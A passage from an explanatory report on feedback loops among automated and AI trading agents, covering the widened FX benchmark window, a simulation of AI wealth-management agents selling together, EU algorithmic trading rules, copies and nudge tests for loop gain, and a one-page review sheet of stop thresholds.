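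The increase in traders' error is clearer. A randomly moving price typically travels about √5, or 2.2, times as far in five minutes as in one, and their simulation of a trader trying to match the rate gave almost the same increase in error. The actual increase was nearly sixfold, partly because the gap between buying and selling prices also widened. It ranged from about double for the euro against the dollar to eleven times for the Australian dollar, though the error for the euro against the Swedish krona fell. Spreading an order over five trades instead of one would cut the simulated error by about 60%, but small orders could not be split this way because the platform's minimum trade was $1 million.

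Banks also significantly modified their strategies around the window after the reform, Ito and Yamada report. Evans and colleagues found that high-frequency traders took other traders' offers more often, and that fewer offers were available. NewChange FX estimated that trading costs rose by a third on average, according to FX Markets' *Wider fix window raised costs for buy side*, although explicit charges for these trades were introduced at about the same time.

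Widening the window further would involve the same trade-off. In Euromoney's *Trading is predictable during WM 4pm fix says Pragma*, Mechner of the trading firm Pragma expected a 30-minute window to remove the remaining predictable pattern but make the rate harder to match. The Full FX's *Want Change at the Fix?* reports that when the benchmark's operator later consulted users, about a third thought five minutes was too short, while others feared larger errors from a longer window. Widening the window is therefore most attractive when few people need to trade at exactly the benchmark price.

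### Simulated wealth-management agents

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares several limits in the same simulated market, where AI agents manage clients' savings. Each agent reads market data, forms a view of 20 large US stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models.

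The agents hold 5% of the market in the main runs. The mix of AI models they use matches chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Half of them sell when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their risky holdings after a client loses 15% from a peak. They trade more after large price moves, because clients ask for advice more often then. Their trades move prices in proportion to the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed, so four times the selling causes twice the fall. Other price changes come from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 days.

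Kohli measured simultaneous selling by the five-day fall in the market that the agents caused in the worst 1% of periods. At a 5% market share, agents caused a fall of at least 1.41% in those periods, compared with 0.62% at a 1% share. The table shows how various measures changed this fall, with 95% intervals. Client benefit is the change in risk-adjusted yearly return.

| Measure | Change in the agents' worst falls | Client benefit, basis points a year |
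|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | 0% ± 5 | +3 ± 22 |
| More personal views for each client | +6% ± 3 | +41 ± 13 |
| Strong random noise in each view | +12% ± 4 | −226 ± 26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +40 ± 13 |
| Different risk settings for each client | −52% ± 6 | −2 ± 28 |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% ± 4 | 0 ± 21 |
| The last three measures together | −63% ± 4 | +36 ± 34 |

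Using more AI providers didn't help because the agents' opinions mostly moved money between stocks, while the whole market fell when risk rules made many agents cut their risky holdings at once. More providers did limit the damage when one provider's model made a mistake. A false pessimistic signal to the dominant provider's agents caused a fall of 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider had a tenth of the agents.

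The most effective measure also depended on the agents' trading rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut them by 19%. When every agent sold after losses instead, slower trading cut them by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. According to Kohli, agents with volatility targets all see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, whereas slower selling after losses reduces the further losses that make others sell.

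The cap took effect when the agents' combined net trading reached 20% of daily volume, and then limited that trading to 10%. On its own, the cap applied on 14.6% of days, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures. One firm could vary its clients' settings and spread out their trades, but a cap on all agents requires a total across firms. Kohli proposes a way to calculate that total without revealing any client's trades.

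In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points. With the three measures, they deepened it by an average of 2.52 points, though the range was very wide. In a replay of the 2008 crash, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold earlier and started buying back before the market reached it.

These results are more informative about agents reacting together to the same news than about feedback. The estimated loop gain was usually small, and including it didn't improve Kohli's forecasts of the worst falls. The simulation also has no arbitrageurs to buy when the agents sell, and the proportions of agents using each risk rule are assumptions. There is still a good case for varying risk settings, since doing so greatly reduced simultaneous selling at no measurable cost to clients.

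### European rules for trading algorithms

Some of these limits are compulsory for investment firms in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to test trading algorithms and control them once they are running. Before launching or substantially changing an algorithm, a firm has to:

- test it in an environment separate from live trading
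- check that it doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and that it works under stress
- set limits on its orders and positions, and on how many products and venues it trades
- get approval from a person whom senior management has designated

During trading, the firm must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and limit how many messages it sends. It also needs a control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, and a way to cancel all its orders at once. The trader in charge and an independent risk team both have to monitor the algorithm in real time.

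Each year, the firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This is mainly a test of capacity. An algorithm that sells 9% of volume could pass by correctly selling twice as much when volume doubles, even though this reaction feeds the loop. The rules don't specifically require firms to run the algorithm alongside others that react to it.

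The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets separate rules for trading venues. Venues must provide a way to test algorithms in disorderly conditions, but a firm can instead declare that it has done such a test and state how. Venues must also limit each member's orders per second and have mechanisms to manage volatility, according to *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, Better Regulation's copy of the UK version.

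The main change in 2026 was guidance, not law. In February the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors (ESMA (2026) followed up a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries with a review of firms' controls, and found that practices varied). It makes several points that matter for feedback loops:

- Traders should not be able to override the firm's strict limits, for example by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.
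- When an algorithm splits a large order, the firm should check the running total as well as each piece. This is meant to stop the algorithm from getting stuck in a loop of its own orders.
- Retraining a machine-learning component is a reason to test again, and many small adjustments can add up to a major change.
- Where feasible, firms should measure how their orders affect the market during the day and adjust their limits accordingly.

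The last recommendation comes closest to measuring loop gain, but it covers only half the loop. The firm also needs to know how much its algorithm reacts to the change it has caused.

### Why replaying past data hides the loop

Developers usually test a trading program by replaying recorded market data and seeing what the program would have done. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) points out that the recorded market can't respond to the program, so a learning program may learn tricks that would fail once other traders reacted.

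For example, programs A and B settled at 1,000 shares a minute each, out of a total of 10,000. Suppose A's owner tests raising its share from 10% to 20% by replaying the recorded volume. A sells 2,000 shares a minute in the test. In live trading, its extra sales raise the total, which makes both programs sell more. The total settles at about 11,430, and A sells 2,286, or 14% more than the test predicted. A replay would give 2,000 no matter how many other programs were following volume, so the owner can't use it to tell whether the loop gain is 0.3 or 1.3.

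The alternative is to run the agent among simulated agents that can react. *ABIDES* (2019) is a market simulator built for this purpose. Its background traders each value an asset by combining an initial estimate with a noisy reading of a real past price. They buy when the simulated price is below their valuation and sell when it is above. This makes the market responsive, but it also pulls the price back towards its recorded path, so a test with only these traders could make a dangerous loop look safe. The simulation also needs agents that follow the same number as the agent being tested.

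### The copies test

The simplest way to include such agents is to run 1, 2, 5 and then 10 copies of the agent together, keeping everything else the same and continuing each run until the measured quantity settles or clearly starts to grow. The table shows the result for a program that sells 9% of volume, when everyone else trades 8,000 shares a minute and each share sold adds one share to the total.

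| Copies | Total volume | Sold by each copy | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,791 | 791 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 9,756 | 878 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 14,545 | 1,309 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 80,000 | 7,200 | 0.90 |

With two copies, each sells only 11% more than one would alone, so a tester who stopped there would probably approve the program. With ten, each sells nine times as much as one would alone. With twelve, the gain would be 1.08 and volume would never settle. The warning sign is a rise in each copy's output as the tester adds copies. For a return-on-spend target, the sign is a rising cost per sale, and for a rank target, it is more effort by each agent for the same places.

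Researchers have started to test language-model traders in a similar way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts decisions measured from language models into a simulated market and finds the number of agents at which their similarity causes a crash. It also tests controls that market rules require but that none of the academic trading designs it rated had implemented. It cites an earlier finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Ten agents built on the same model may therefore behave much more like exact copies than their owners expect.

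Identical copies are still a harsh test if real agents have different settings. Repeating the ten-copy run with varied settings is useful because Kohli's results suggest that variation can greatly reduce simultaneous selling. If varied settings solve the problem, the owner can adopt them but can't assume that other owners will do the same.

The test can also miss loops between different kinds of agent. Two shops that copy each other's price will never move from their starting price, so copies of the price-matching program would look harmless in a test. The price rises to $35 only when one shop knows it is being copied and chooses its most profitable price. At least one run should therefore include the kinds of rival the agent will really face.

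### The nudge test

The second test measures the gain directly. The tester raises the number by 1% for one round and records how much the agents' reactions change it in the next. If they raise it by 0.6%, the gain is 0.6 and the total amplification is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If they lower it by 0.6%, the gain is −0.6 and the agents partly cancel the change.

The gain is easiest to measure in a simulator, where the tester can run the market twice with the same random events, once with the nudge and once without, and subtract one result from the other. Kohli used paired runs in this way to compare limits. Without pairing, ordinary variation can easily hide the effect. If the number varies randomly by 5% each round, the tester would need about 2,500 nudges to measure the gain to within about 0.1, even if they already knew the normal average.

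A 1% nudge may also be too small. An agent that sells only after a 15% loss won't react to it, so the tester should try larger changes in both directions. The tester should also follow the change for several rounds, because some agents may take longer to react.

An owner shouldn't test an agent by placing orders to move a real market, since this could be illegal manipulation. The owner can safely change the reading that the agent receives in a test environment, but this measures only that agent's reaction. An exchange or website can test all the agents in its own simulated environment.

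When a direct nudge is impossible, Kohli estimates the gain from past data on how far prices move when agents trade and how much agents trade after prices move. Suppose the price falls by 0.1% when agents sell 1% of daily volume, and they sell 3% of daily volume after each 1% fall in price. The gain is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. This method can overstate the agents' effect on prices, because bad news can make agents sell and prices fall at the same time. A nudge avoids this problem because the tester chooses when it happens.

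### Finding stable settings with few trials

After testing, an owner may still have to try several versions of an agent in real use. Each trial can take a lot of resources even when data are plentiful. In September 2026 Farina and Perdomo proposed a method that needs few trials. They give the example of a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can launch a new model only a few dozen times a year.

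Their method launches one version and observes the data that version produces. It uses the slope of the loss on those data to rule out a large part of the remaining range of settings. It repeats this and ends with a list of versions and a probability for each. For each prediction, the owner then picks a version at random according to these probabilities. On the data that this mixture produces, no single version would have done noticeably better.

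The number of trials is roughly *d* × log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of adjustable settings and ε is the acceptable error. With five settings and an error of 0.01, that is about 23 trials, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Their earlier approach, which averages over the history of a learning algorithm, would typically need about 10,000. They also proved that when high accuracy is needed, no method can do much better in the worst case.

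If the loss is bowl-shaped, the guarantee holds however strongly predictions affect the data. If the feedback strength is also at or below the stability threshold of 1, and the usual smoothness conditions hold, the owner can average the settings in the mixture to get a single stable version. Earlier methods did not guarantee a stable version at exactly 1.

The method assumes that a given version always produces the same kind of data. This is its main limitation for most owners in a shared market, because rivals that keep learning would break the assumption. A stable mixture may also produce a harmful result, and a model with thousands of settings would need an impractical number of trials. The method is therefore most promising for an agent with a few settings in a market that changes slowly.

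### A one-page review sheet

The thresholds below are rules of thumb for a program that trades every minute, and an owner should set stricter ones if mistakes are expensive. The thresholds leave room for errors in the estimated gain. If the true gain is 0.1 above the estimate, amplification is 2.5 instead of 2 at an estimate of 0.5, but 10 instead of 5 at an estimate of 0.8.

| Figure to record | When to stop or make a change | Who is told |
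|---|---|---|
| Share of the number that comes from agents reacting to it | If it could be above 50%, look again for a replacement target | Agent's owner |
| Loop gain from the nudge test | Above 0.5, set a fixed ceiling on output before launch; above 0.8, don't launch | Owner and risk team |
| Output per copy with ten copies, divided by output with one | Above 2, lower the share or vary the settings, then test again | Owner and risk team |
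| Time taken to switch the agent off in the last drill | If longer than one round, fix this before launch | Manager who approves the launch |
| Output each minute | At the ceiling for three minutes in a row, pause | Trader on duty and risk team |
| Price change since the order began | 2% against the owner, pause | Trader on duty and risk team |
| Live number compared with its usual level at that time of day | Three times the usual level, pause and look for a cause | Trader on duty, risk team and broker |
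| Changes to the agent, and the number of similar agents | After retraining or a new target, or if similar agents double, repeat both tests | Owner, risk team and manager who approved the launch |
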